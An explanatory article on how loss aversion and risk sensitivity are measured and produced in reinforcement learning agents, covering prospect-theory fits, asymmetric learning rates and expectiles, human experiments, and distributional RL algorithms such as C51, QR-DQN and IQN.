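# Mechanistic sources of risk-sensitive behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

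## What is a risk attitude, and what does a fitted loss-aversion model measure?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A risk attitude is an agent's tendency to prefer or avoid an uncertain option when a sure one has the same average payoff. Economists and psychologists first studied risk attitudes in people, and their best-known tool is a model of choice in which a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Researchers fit the model to a series of choices to estimate how much more the loss counts, a number called the loss-aversion coefficient λ. A λ of 2 means that losing 10 counts as much as gaining 20.

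We can apply the same procedure to an artificial agent by offering it gambles, recording which ones it accepts and rejects, and computing a λ from its choices. The meaning of this λ is less obvious, because an agent can refuse a gamble for many reasons. Its designers may have put extra weight on bad outcomes in its objective, or its learning rule may respond unevenly to good and bad surprises. It may also act in an environment where some failures are permanent, so caution earns more reward over time.

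### How a reinforcement learning agent values an action

At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the agent receives a reward (a number) and finds itself in a new state. In chess the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The agent's task is to collect a large return, which is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay:

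return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 on the third step adds 81 to the return.

An action value, or Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. If the estimates are correct and the agent always picks the best action afterwards, they satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is the expected sum of its immediate reward and the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

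The agent does not know these averages and has to learn them from experience. The classic method is Q-learning, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces to a 1989 doctoral thesis by Watkins. After each step the agent computes a prediction error δ, the gap between what it received (plus what it now expects) and what it had predicted, and moves its estimate a fraction η of the way:

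δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η·δ

Suppose a coin flip pays 100 on heads and nothing on tails, after which the game ends. The agent's current estimate for flipping is 40, and η is 0.1. Heads gives a prediction error of +60 and raises the estimate to 46, while tails gives −40 and lowers it to 36. These average 41, so the estimate tends to rise. It stops rising on average at 50, where heads adds 5 and tails subtracts 5. With a fixed η, the estimate keeps fluctuating around 50 with a standard deviation of about 11, but its centre is the lottery's mean. The rule adds no bonus or penalty for the spread of outcomes.

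### What the coin flip is worth

The standard measure of a risk attitude is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values exactly as much as a given gamble. For a coin flip with a mean payoff of 50, a risk-neutral agent has a certainty equivalent of 50. An agent that would accept a sure 40 instead of the flip is risk-averse, and one that would refuse any sure amount below 60 is risk-seeking.

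Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured how people value this lottery. They showed 25 graduate students a series of lotteries, each next to seven sure amounts, and asked for a preference in every pair. A second round with more closely spaced amounts narrowed down the point at which each student switched. For an even chance of $0 or $100, the median certainty equivalent was $36, well below the mean of $50. For an even chance of losing $0 or $100, it was −$42, which is risk-seeking because the typical student would prefer a gamble that loses $50 on average to a sure loss of $45.

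The pattern reversed at small probabilities. The students valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its mean. The same person can therefore be risk-averse about one lottery and risk-seeking about another, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded from the weak correlations across types of lottery that there is no general trait of risk aversion. Calling an agent "risk-averse" is thus not very informative unless the gambles are specified.

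### The parts of the loss-aversion model

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed a model to account for choices like these. Value in their theory attaches to gains and losses, not to final wealth, and decision weights take the place of probabilities. The version that researchers usually fit has a value function with two branches:

v(x) = x^ρ for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^ρ for a loss (x < 0)

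The quantity x is the outcome minus a reference point, the level that counts as neither gain nor loss. The exponent ρ sets the curvature. When ρ is below 1, each additional dollar matters a little less than the one before. For example, at ρ = 0.88 a gain of 200 is worth 1.84 times as much as a gain of 100, rather than twice as much. The coefficient λ multiplies only losses.

A weighting function w(p) then replaces each probability p. Tversky and Kahneman used the form

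w(p) = p^κ / (p^κ + (1 − p)^κ)^(1/κ)

which, for κ below 1, inflates small probabilities and shrinks moderate and large ones. Their median estimates were ρ = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with κ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The last part turns values into choices. Real choosers are inconsistent, so the model assigns each choice a probability through a softmax rule. If U is the value of a gamble minus the value of refusing it, then

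P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·U))

The choice sensitivity β controls how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either option, and at high β it nearly always chooses the higher-valued one, even when the difference is small.

With these estimates, the model treats the 50% chance of winning the coin flip as if it were about 42%. Combined with the curvature, this makes the flip worth $37.40, close to the $36 that the students gave. Curvature alone would make it worth $45.50. λ has no effect on these values, because a lottery that pays $0 or $100 contains no loss when the reference point is zero. An agent could therefore be risk-averse enough to value the flip at $36 and still have a λ of exactly 1, which means no loss aversion. Measuring loss aversion requires lotteries that include losses.

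### The reference point decides what counts as a loss

That conclusion holds only while zero is the reference point. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people think of a $20 bet on a coin as winning or losing $20 from their current position, not as a choice between levels of total wealth. But the reference point can shift, and when it does, the meaning of the fitted λ changes too.

Suppose the value function is linear (ρ = 1), probabilities are not distorted, and λ = 2. With a reference point of 0, the flip is worth 50, as before. If the reference point is 50 instead, heads is a gain of 50 and tails a loss of 50, so the flip has the value 0.5 · 50 − 0.5 · 2 · 50 = −25. Because losses count double, a sure loss of 12.5 has the same value, so the flip is now worth a sure 37.5. Changing the reference point has made the agent risk-averse instead of risk-neutral, although the lottery and λ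 are the same.

The reference point might also be the agent's own expectation of the gamble. *Lossed in translation*, a paper on drawing honest probability estimates out of loss-averse people, gives the value of a 50–50 lottery in that case as (x₂ + λx₁)/(1 + λ), where x₁ is the lower payoff and x₂ the higher. For the coin flip with λ = 2 this is 100/3, or 33.3. Direct calculation fills in the rest of the picture:

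| Reference point | Heads counts as | Tails counts as | Certainty equivalent at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | gain of 100 | neither | 50 |
| 33.3 | gain of 66.7 | loss of 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 50 | gain of 50 | loss of 50 | 37.5 |
| 100 | neither | loss of 100 | 50 |

A loss weight of λ = 2 produces risk aversion only when the reference point falls strictly between the two payoffs. If the reference point is 100, every payoff is a loss, so λ multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels.

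Tversky and Kahneman found a similar pattern in their students. In one problem, the students compared an even chance of −$20 or $50 with an even chance of −$50 or some amount x. The second gamble's worse outcome was $30 lower, and to make up for it the students wanted the better outcome to be $62 higher, about twice the difference. When the experimenters raised the three fixed amounts by $70, so that no loss remained, the students wanted only $29 more, about equal to the difference.

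It is hard to choose a reference point for an artificial agent, because the zero of a reward scale is often just the designer's convention. In a one-step task, adding 10 to every reward doesn't change what an average-maximizing agent chooses, but it can change which rewards are negative, and therefore which outcomes an analyst who uses zero as the reference point counts as losses.

### How a fit turns choices into a λ

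Since λ shows itself only where a possible gain stands against a possible loss, experiments that measure it rely on mixed gambles. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models (2026)* makes the restriction explicit in its analysis of choices by language models, which it found roughly loss-neutral. The usual mixed gamble offers an even chance of a gain G or a loss L, and the subject accepts or refuses. With linear value and plain probabilities,

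U = 0.5·G − 0.5·λ·L

so the model makes acceptance more likely than refusal exactly when G is more than λ times L.

Maximum likelihood is the method of choosing the parameters that make the observed choices as probable as possible. In a toy case, an agent refuses a gamble of +16 or −10 and accepts one of +24 or −10. With β fixed at 0.7 and λ at 2, the model gives each response a probability of 0.80, and the pair a probability of 0.64. If λ were 1, the refusal would have a probability of only 0.11. If λ were 3, the acceptance would have that probability instead. Either alternative gives the pair a probability of about 0.11, so maximum likelihood favours λ = 2 among these three values. A computer does the same with hundreds of choices, adding logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and adjusts λ and β together. Broadly, λ depends on the ratio of gain to loss at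 which the agent switches between refusing and accepting, and β on how sharply it switches.

In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives*, Chib, De Martino and colleagues (2012) gave participants $40 to cover possible losses and had them decide whether to accept each of 512 gambles, with gains from $10 to $40 and losses from $5 to $20. The median λ was 2.09 in one group of 12 and 2.20 in a second group of 20. Other laboratories skip the explicit value function and run a logistic regression of acceptance on the gain and the loss, then divide the loss weight by the gain weight. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* uses this method with 144 choices per person. If value is linear, the two procedures fit the same model, because the regression weights are β/2 on the gain and −βλ/2 on the loss,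 and β drops out of the ratio.

If value is curved, the ratio at which an agent switches does not determine λ. When gains and losses share an exponent ρ, the agent is indifferent at G^ρ = λ·L^ρ, or G = λ^(1/ρ) · L. An agent that switches at a gain-to-loss ratio of 2 could have λ = 2 with ρ = 1, λ = 1.84 with ρ = 0.88, or λ = 1.41 with ρ = 0.5. All three give the same boundary between accepted and rejected gambles, so only differences in how consistently the agent chooses at larger and smaller stakes could tell them apart. Careful studies therefore add gambles without losses, where choices depend on ρ but not λ. Chib and colleagues gave the second group 216 such choices and estimated a median exponent of 0.83 from them separately, though they kept value linear in the fit for λ. *Dual-task effects of walking-speed on inhibitory control and decision-making under risk* fits both kinds of trial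 at once.

A fitted λ depends on the model used to estimate it. Tversky and Kahneman's students wanted a possible win of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100, which gives a λ of 2.02 in the bare linear model. The full model with their median estimates (λ = 2.25, plus curvature and probability weighting) predicts about $274. This gap doesn't refute the model, because medians of separate parameters need not reproduce a median response, but it is a good reason to check what else was in each fit before comparing λ values across papers. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* puts the human figure at around 2, citing a meta-analysis with a range of 1.8 to 2.1, and also points to dissenting work. Some of the dissent is about the measurement itself. In *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021) found that a person's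 λ from one half of a set of choices barely predicted their λ from the other half.

### Choosing as if losses counted double

Suppose a loss-aversion model fits an agent's choices well, with λ = 2. The fit is evidence that the agent chooses as if losses counted double, meaning that a model with a double weight on losses reproduces its choices. It is weak evidence at best that some part of the agent weighs losses double, such as a line of code that multiplies every negative reward by two before the learning update. This is because the model is fitted only to choices, and many different mechanisms can produce the same ones.

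Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, trace the "as if" doctrine in economics to a 1953 essay by Milton Friedman, and their first example of it is prospect theory. Under a literal reading of the theory, a person transforms every probability and payoff, multiplies them, sums the results for each lottery on offer, and chooses the lottery with the largest total. Berg and Gigerenzer think hardly anyone would defend this as an account of how people decide. This objection is somewhat weaker for artificial agents, which can be programmed to carry out these steps. Their other objection applies equally to artificial agents. Extra parameters always improve the fit to data already in hand, and the real test of a model is whether it predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

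A fitted λ does not always measure how someone weighs losses against gains. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* computed λ for 21 people and excluded four with implausible values. One was 38, which would mean that losing a dollar mattered as much to that person as winning 38 dollars. The study's explanation is that such people may ignore the gain and accept any gamble whose loss is below some limit. The regression then assigns almost no weight to gains, and since λ is the loss weight divided by the gain weight, it becomes very large. If a different rule of thumb produced a λ of 2.1, it would be mistaken for ordinary loss aversion.

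The difference matters for predicting new choices. Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia, in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, point out that a bias toward refusing, regardless of the amounts, also makes people turn down favourable mixed gambles. One agent might weigh losses double and accept a 50/50 gamble when G exceeds 2L. Another might weigh gains and losses equally but subtract 5 from the value of every gamble, so it accepts when G exceeds L + 10. With a possible loss of 10, both switch at a gain of 20, so no number of choices at that loss can distinguish them. At a loss of 100, the first agent needs a gain above 200, while the second needs one above 110. At a loss of 2, the order reverses, and the thresholds are 4 for the first and 12 for the second.

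In people, evidence for the second claim has to come from something other than their choices. Chib and colleagues scanned participants' brains during a motor task played for money. As the stakes rose, activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in processing reward, fell more in participants with a higher λ (a correlation of 0.60, in only 12 people). The claim is easier to check in artificial agents because, as Rawat notes, a designer specifies the reward function, whereas economists have to infer a person's utility from behaviour. One can read the agent's objective and learning rule to see whether they include a loss weight.

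Some agents have a loss weight built into their objective. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to maximize the prospect-theory value of their total reward, with λ = 2.25 and an exponent of 0.88 as the running example. They prove that such an agent may need to track the reward it has collected so far in order to choose well, which a table of accepted gambles would not suggest. For example, suppose the reference point is a total of zero and the agent is offered a coin flip for +50 or −50. An agent with nothing risks a loss, but an agent already holding 60 ends with 110 or 10, a gain either way. An agent that doubles each negative reward as it arrives would treat the two situations alike. Prospect-theory behaviour can also appear without a loss weight in the objective. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality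 in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) obtains it from ordinary reward maximization in a dangerous environment.

### Gambles in words and gambles learned by trial

The experiments with mixed gambles all state the terms outright. A human participant or a language model can read that a coin flip will decide between winning $20 and losing $10. The Q-learning agent above has no input for "50%", so it has no stated probability to which a weighting function could apply. It pulls a lever many times, and its only information about the odds is in a single running estimate.

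Fitting λ to gambles of this second kind therefore means also fitting a model of learning. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a standard psychological test, the player draws cards from four decks and has to discover which ones pay. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior (2025)* compares people and language models on this task using a model with four parameters: λ, a curvature, a learning rate and a choice consistency, which plays the same role as β. The model passes each payoff through the two-branched value function and uses the result to update the deck's value. A player who abandons a deck after one large loss might have a high λ or a high learning rate.

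Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show that confusions of this sort happen in practice. They reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a two-stage learning task using two models, one based only on average reward and one that can give extra weight to bad possibilities. The second model described about 40% of the participants better. Under it, the clearly risk-averse participants also appeared to learn faster and to be less prone to repeating their last choice out of habit than under the first model. A risk-averse player avoids unfamiliar options and so sticks with a known one for longer, even after a run of bad results. When Gagne and Dayan simulated risk-averse players with no habit and fitted the simpler model to their choices, the estimated learning rates were too low and the fit showed a habit that did not exist.

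## What happens when an agent learns more from bad surprises than from good ones?

The Q-learning rule multiplies every prediction error by the same η, so a good surprise and an equally large bad one cancel out. Two separate learning rates remove that balance:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η+·δ if δ > 0

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η−·δ if δ < 0

When the learning rate for bad surprises (η−) is larger than the rate for good ones (η+), the agent's estimate of an uncertain option settles below that option's mean payoff. This happens with no other change to the agent, which still receives the raw rewards and has no penalty for risk in its objective.

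In the coin flip between 0 and 100, with η+ = 0.05, η− = 0.1 and a current estimate of 40, heads gives a prediction error of +60 and raises the estimate by 3, while tails gives −40 and lowers it by 4. The estimate therefore tends to fall from 40, whereas with a single rate it tended to rise. The average change is zero at 33.3, where heads adds 3.33 and tails subtracts 3.33. The value of a sure 40 settles at 40, because a fixed payment causes no prediction errors once the agent has learned it. The agent therefore prefers the sure 40 to a gamble worth 50 on average.

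### The resting point is an expectile

Call the payoff X and the estimate m. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward pushes are equal on average:

η+ · average of max(X − m, 0) = η− · average of max(m − X, 0)

Statisticians call the m that solves this equation an expectile. With equal rates it is the mean. For the coin flip the equation reads η+ · 0.5 · (100 − m) = η− · 0.5 · m, so

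m = 100 · η+ / (η+ + η−)

which is 33.3 whenever η− is twice η+. Rates of 0.005 and 0.01 lead to the same place as 0.05 and 0.1, only more slowly and with less fluctuation around it.

In *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning*, Clavier, Rachelson and colleagues (2024) define the expectile differently, as the m that minimizes a squared error weighted by τ for outcomes above m and by 1 − τ for outcomes below it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance equation again, with τ = η+/(η+ + η−), so a two-to-one asymmetry corresponds to τ = 1/3. A programmer can therefore give an agent the asymmetry without two learning rates, by changing only the error function that trains its value network. Together, several learners with different values of τ would also describe the spread of the payoffs.

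Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, put the asymmetry under the control of one number between −1 and 1. They call it κ, and it has nothing to do with the κ in Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function. The rule multiplies positive prediction errors by 1 − κ and negative ones by 1 + κ. At κ = 1/3 the factors are 2/3 and 4/3, which is two to one. Mihatsch and Neuneier show that the estimates still converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Direct calculation gives the resting points for three lotteries:

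| κ | Weight on bad surprises relative to good | 5% chance of 100 | Coin flip for 100 | 95% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 66.7 | 97.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 90.5 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.3 | 5 | 50 |

A positive κ lowers the value of every lottery in the table, and a negative κ raises it. So no single κ could reproduce the behaviour of the students who undervalued the coin flip but paid nearly three times the mean for a 5% chance.

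As κ approaches 1, the value of each lottery approaches its worst possible payoff. *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998), an early version of the work, describes an agent that chose at each step between cash and an artificial stock. The stock's price tended to rise, but a crash became more likely at higher prices. At κ = 0.3 the agent became more reluctant to buy, and at κ = 0.8 it was also quicker to sell. At κ = 0.9 it chose the stock in only five of the possible situations, and the pure worst-case agent never invested, since the price could always fall. Over 10,000 simulated runs from a state where a crash was likely, milder agents with κ of 0.2 and 0.4 had fewer losses than the neutral agent, with no significant difference in the distribution of gains.

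### The agent compares each outcome with its own estimate

The asymmetric learner compares each outcome with what it currently expects, not with a fixed reference point. Winning 20 is a bad surprise for an agent that expected to win 40, and losing 20 is a good surprise for one that expected to lose 40. This is why the agent undervalues the coin flip even though neither payoff is negative.

Because the agent compares each payoff with its current estimate, adding a constant to all the payoffs of a one-step gamble adds the same constant to the gamble's learned value. If the agent learns twice as fast from bad surprises as from good ones, its value for a coin flip between 200 and 300 settles at 233.3, and its value for one between −100 and 0 settles at −66.7. Both are 16.7 below the average payoff, which is the amount the agent would give up to avoid the uncertainty. Doubling the payoffs doubles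 that amount. The asymmetry can also look like loss aversion, because the same agent gives a 50/50 gamble between gaining G and losing L a positive value exactly when G exceeds 2L, as would a loss-aversion model with λ = 2.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalize the rule by passing the prediction error δ through a function u before the update. The estimate m then settles where the average of u(X − m) equals a chosen constant, usually zero. If u is a straight line, the estimate is the mean, and if u is a line with a kink at zero, the update is the κ rule. The agent is risk-averse if u is concave, meaning that its slope falls as δ rises, and risk-seeking if u is convex.

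Some functions mix the two. In one example from Shen and colleagues, u is 0.5·δ² for good surprises and −δ² for bad ones. They show that this function inflates small probabilities of the better outcome and shrinks large ones, as prospect theory's weighting function does for gains. For the lotteries above, it values a 5% chance of 100 at 14.0, the coin flip at 41.4 and a 95% chance at 75.5. The first figure happens to match the $14 that Tversky and Kahneman's students gave. The rule inflates small probabilities without a weighting function because a rare win is a large surprise to an agent with a low estimate, and squaring magnifies large surprises more than small ones.

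Such a rule can reproduce only part of prospect theory. Whatever the shape of u, subtracting $100 from both payoffs of the flip subtracts $100 from its value. A learner that valued the winning version at $36, as the students did, would therefore value the losing version at −$64. The students valued it at −$42, although the comparison is loose because they read the odds instead of learning them. To be cautious about gains and bold about equal losses, a learner needs something besides a transformed surprise, such as a fixed zero or a particular starting estimate.

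### Chance transitions get distorted weights too

In a task with several steps, the prediction error also includes the value of the next state, so an agent can have a bad surprise without receiving a bad reward. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 100 or a state worth 0. Without discounting, the action's value settles at 33.3 for an agent that learns twice as much from bad surprises as from good ones. An ordinary planner would compute the same value if it assigned the good state a probability of only one third. Doubling negative rewards would have no effect here, because no reward is negative.

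Clavier and colleagues prove more generally that taking a low expectile at each step is equivalent to planning against the worst set of next-state probabilities within certain bounds. At τ = 1/3, the probability of one next state can grow relative to another by at most a factor of two. This pessimism can be useful if the real environment differs from the one used in training. They trained simulated robots with and without the expectile and then varied the physics. In one test with a walking robot, the lowest average score across the altered versions was about 2,770 with a tuned expectile and 680 with TD3, a standard algorithm. The expectile method had the better worst-case score in all 15 tests.

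The distortion applies at every step, so the value an agent learns for a gamble depends on how many stages the gamble has. A 25% chance of winning 100, with nothing otherwise, has a mean of 25. The two-to-one learner values it at 14.3 if a single draw decides the outcome. If the agent must instead win two coin flips in a row, which gives the same 25% chance, it values reaching the second flip at 33.3 and the whole gamble at a third of that, or 11.1.

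The gap is larger for repeated gambles. Ten coin flips that each yield 100 or 0 have a mean total of 500, and the good and bad results partly offset each other, so the expectile of the total at τ = 1/3 is about 455. The step-by-step learner subtracts the full 16.7 from the mean of every flip and arrives at 333. Clavier and colleagues note that their method does not converge to the expectile of the whole return. With the same κ, an agent can therefore look moderately cautious in single gambles and become far more cautious over a long horizon.

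### Does the asymmetry describe people?

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, tested the rule on 16 people playing simulated slot machines. One machine always paid 20 cents and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. Three more paid fixed amounts of 0, 0 and 40 cents. Participants had to learn the payoffs by playing. The 234 trials in the brain scanner included 30 choices between the sure 20 cents and the gamble. Other trials offered only one machine, so that participants kept learning about machines they might otherwise have abandoned.

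Most participants preferred the sure machine, though a few preferred the gamble. Niv and colleagues fitted η+ and η− to each person's choices and computed (η− − η+)/(η− + η+). This ratio correlated at 0.90 with how often the person took the sure 20 cents. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learning rates were fitted to data that included those same choices. A comparison with a rival model is better evidence. The rival model has one learning rate but allows 40 cents to be worth more or less than twice as much as 20. Both models have the same number of parameters, and the model with two learning rates fitted better for 15 of the 16 people.

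As a partly independent check, Niv and colleagues used scans of activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to reward prediction errors, to estimate how much each machine was worth to each person. People with a higher estimate for the sure machine than for the gamble also chose more cautiously (correlation 0.60). The estimates for the machines with fixed payoffs did not show the curvature related to risk taking that the rival model predicted. With 16 participants and only one risky machine, the experiment could not establish whether the effect grows with the size of the gamble as the expectile formula requires.

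Shen and colleagues reached a similar result in a longer task. Thirty people invested between 0 and 3 euros in a fictional stock, for 80 rounds of three decisions each, and the amounts they invested determined which market conditions they met next. Bold investment led to the most profitable path, but only 17 of the 30 mainly followed it. Shen and colleagues compared models by a score that penalizes extra parameters. Transforming the rewards improved the score by 23 points over ordinary Q-learning, and transforming the prediction errors improved it by 500.

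For most participants, the fitted function flattened out for large surprises in both directions. Shen and colleagues consider this consistent with prospect theory, whose value function has the same shape. But here the function applies to surprises, so flattening makes the agent undervalue rare prizes, which is the opposite of squaring's effect. With one such function from their paper (the square root of a good surprise, and −1.5 times the square root of a bad one), the agent's estimate for a 5% chance of 100 would settle at about 0.1, although the average payoff is 5.

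A model with two learning rates can closely fit the choices of a learner that has only one. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, simulated agents with a single learning rate and a reward signal that levels off as rewards grow. One version of the signal is R²/(c² + R²), where R is the reward and c is a constant. At c = 20, a sure 20 has a value of 0.50 and an even chance of 0 or 40 averages 0.40, so the agent avoids the gamble. At c = 60, the values are 0.10 and 0.15, so the agent seeks it. When Louie fitted the two-rate model to such agents, it matched their choices well, but its estimated learning rates were wrongly unequal. This is a serious problem for any study that fits only the two-rate model. It is less serious for the slot-machine study, because its rival model allowed any ratio between the values of 40 and 20 cents, including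 the ratios that Louie's signal produces.

### When does the asymmetry pay?

Learning more from bad surprises makes an agent's estimates inaccurate. In *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, Homma and Takezawa (2024) used simulated evolution to examine whether this always reduces reward. Over 5,000 generations, agents inherited their learning rates for good and bad surprises (η+ and η−) from the previous generation and learned to choose between two options with normally distributed payoffs.

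In environments where the safer option paid more on average, η− rose to between 0.63 and 0.93 and exceeded η+, which stayed near its starting average of 0.5. Where the riskier option paid more, η− usually fell below 0.25 and η+ was larger, with three exceptions among 35 environments. Homma and Takezawa then gave each agent four separate tasks in its lifetime. If the riskier option was better in at least one of them, η+ was larger than η− on average, and agents that had evolved with both kinds of task generally learned to pick the better option in each.

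This is probably because an agent learns only about the option it chooses. If it reacts strongly to one bad draw, it may abandon a risky option before finding out that the option is better. With a small η−, it keeps trying the risky option. If the safer option is better, an agent with a fairly small η− still learns this from repeated experience. However, the simulations do not show that two learning rates are necessary, because agents with one evolved learning rate performed about as well.

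The evolved agents had η+ above η−, so the expectile formula predicts that they would overvalue gambles. But when Homma and Takezawa offered them two options with equal positive means, the largest group almost always chose the safer one. With equal negative means, more of them chose the riskier one. The formula gives the value at which an estimate settles if the agent keeps sampling the option, but these agents could stop sampling it. Their estimates also started at zero, so when payoffs were mostly positive, the first option to give a good payoff looked better than the untried one, and the agent might keep choosing it. When payoffs were mostly negative, whatever the agent tried soon looked worse than the alternative, so it kept switching.

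## Does learning the whole distribution of returns make an agent sensitive to risk?

A Q-learning agent estimates only the mean return of each action, so it cannot distinguish a sure 50 from a coin flip between 0 and 100. A distributional agent can, because it estimates how likely each possible return is. But standard distributional agents still pick the action with the highest mean, as Q-learning does, so learning the distribution does not make them sensitive to risk. That would require a rule for choosing actions that uses something besides the mean.

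### The distributional Bellman equation

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, take the averages out of the Bellman equation and work with the random quantities themselves:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γ · Z(S′, A′)

Z(s, a) is the random return from taking action a in state s, and its mean is the Q-value. The randomness comes from the immediate reward R, the next state S′ and action A′, and everything that happens afterwards. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 and then leads to the coin flip, with γ = 0.9. Discounting turns the flip's rewards of 0 and 100 into 0 and 90, and adding the immediate reward gives 10 and 100. The action's return is therefore 10 or 100 with equal probability, but Q-learning would estimate only the mean, 55.

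This distribution describes randomness in the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about it. An agent that has tried a lever only twice, and won both times, can learn a distribution in which winning looks nearly certain. Learning a distribution therefore does not by itself make an agent cautious about options it has rarely tried.

### Three ways to store a distribution

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so each algorithm approximates it. C51, by Bellemare and colleagues, uses 51 fixed returns called atoms, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. A neural network learns a probability for each atom. After a step, the algorithm discounts every atom of the next state's distribution and adds the reward. The results usually fall between atoms, so the algorithm splits each result's probability between the two nearest atoms. It then trains the network to predict the new probabilities,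 using the same loss used to train image classifiers.

With atoms at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the algorithm stores a sure payment of 90 as a 40% chance of 75 and a 60% chance of 100. This keeps the mean at 90 but represents a certain payment as a small gamble. It also cuts returns above the top atom to 100, so it stores a coin flip between 0 and 200 as one between 0 and 100. The agent then values the flip at 50 and would take a sure 60 instead, although the flip is worth 100 on average.

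QR-DQN, from Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixes the probabilities and lets the returns move. The network outputs N returns for each action, each standing for an equal share of the probability. The i-th of them, θᵢ, estimates a quantile, the return that the outcome falls below with probability τᵢ. With N = 4, the levels τᵢ are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The quantile loss that trains them depends on the gap u between the observed return and the estimate:

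loss = τ · u if u ≥ 0

loss = (1 − τ) · (−u) if u < 0

At a high level such as 0.875, guessing too low costs seven times as much as guessing too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up. Following the slope of this loss gives a simple update with step size η:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η·τᵢ if the return is at or above θᵢ

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η·(1 − τᵢ) if the return is below θᵢ

Suppose all four estimates for the coin flip start at 40 and η is 8. Direct calculation gives:

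| Level τ | After heads (100) | After tails (0) | Average change | Settles near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 41 | 33 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.375 | 43 | 35 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 45 | 37 | +1 | 100 |
| 0.875 | 47 | 39 | +3 | 100 |

Two of the estimates drift down to the losing payoff and two drift up to the winning one, so the agent ends with an accurate picture of the flip. The rule resembles the asymmetric learning that produces expectiles, except that the step here depends only on whether the surprise was good or bad, and not on its size. (The version that scored best on Atari games smooths the loss near zero, where size does matter.)

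*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the third algorithm, IQN. Its network takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that level, so it can estimate returns at any level instead of a fixed set. To value an action, the agent draws 32 levels at random between 0 and 1 and averages the network's outputs.

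### Choosing by the mean discards the spread

In their standard form, all three algorithms choose the action with the highest estimated mean return. The QR-DQN agent above averages 0, 0, 100 and 100 to get 50, so it takes the flip over a sure 40, even though it estimates that half of the flip's outcomes are zero. Bellemare and colleagues left choosing actions based on the full distribution to future work.

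In an example from their paper, one action always gives a reward of 0, and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. The means are equal, so an agent that maximizes the mean has no reason to prefer either action, despite the difference in spread. Under one rule for breaking the tie, the agent switches between the two actions forever. Its estimate of the mean stays at zero, but its estimate of the distribution keeps alternating between a certain 0 and an even chance of +1 or −1.

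Yet these agents play much better than DQN, the standard combination of Q-learning with a neural network. The IQN paper reports median scores across 57 Atari games, with human play set at 100%, of 79% for DQN, 178% for C51, 193% for QR-DQN and 218% for IQN. If the agents use only the mean, it is odd that learning the rest of the distribution helps so much.

Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the source of the difference by pairing two learners. One keeps a mean and the other a distribution with the same mean, and both receive exactly the same experience. Suppose the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, and the distributional learner mixes a fraction η of the new distribution into the old one. The mean of the mixture is

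(1 − η) · old mean + η · new mean = old mean + η·δ

which is the ordinary update. The two learners therefore agree on every mean at every step, and they make the same choices whenever choice depends on means. Lyle and colleagues prove that this also holds for fixed atoms, provided the atoms span all attainable returns. It holds for linear function approximation as well, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state, if the learner adjusts cumulative probabilities (the chance of a return at or below each atom).

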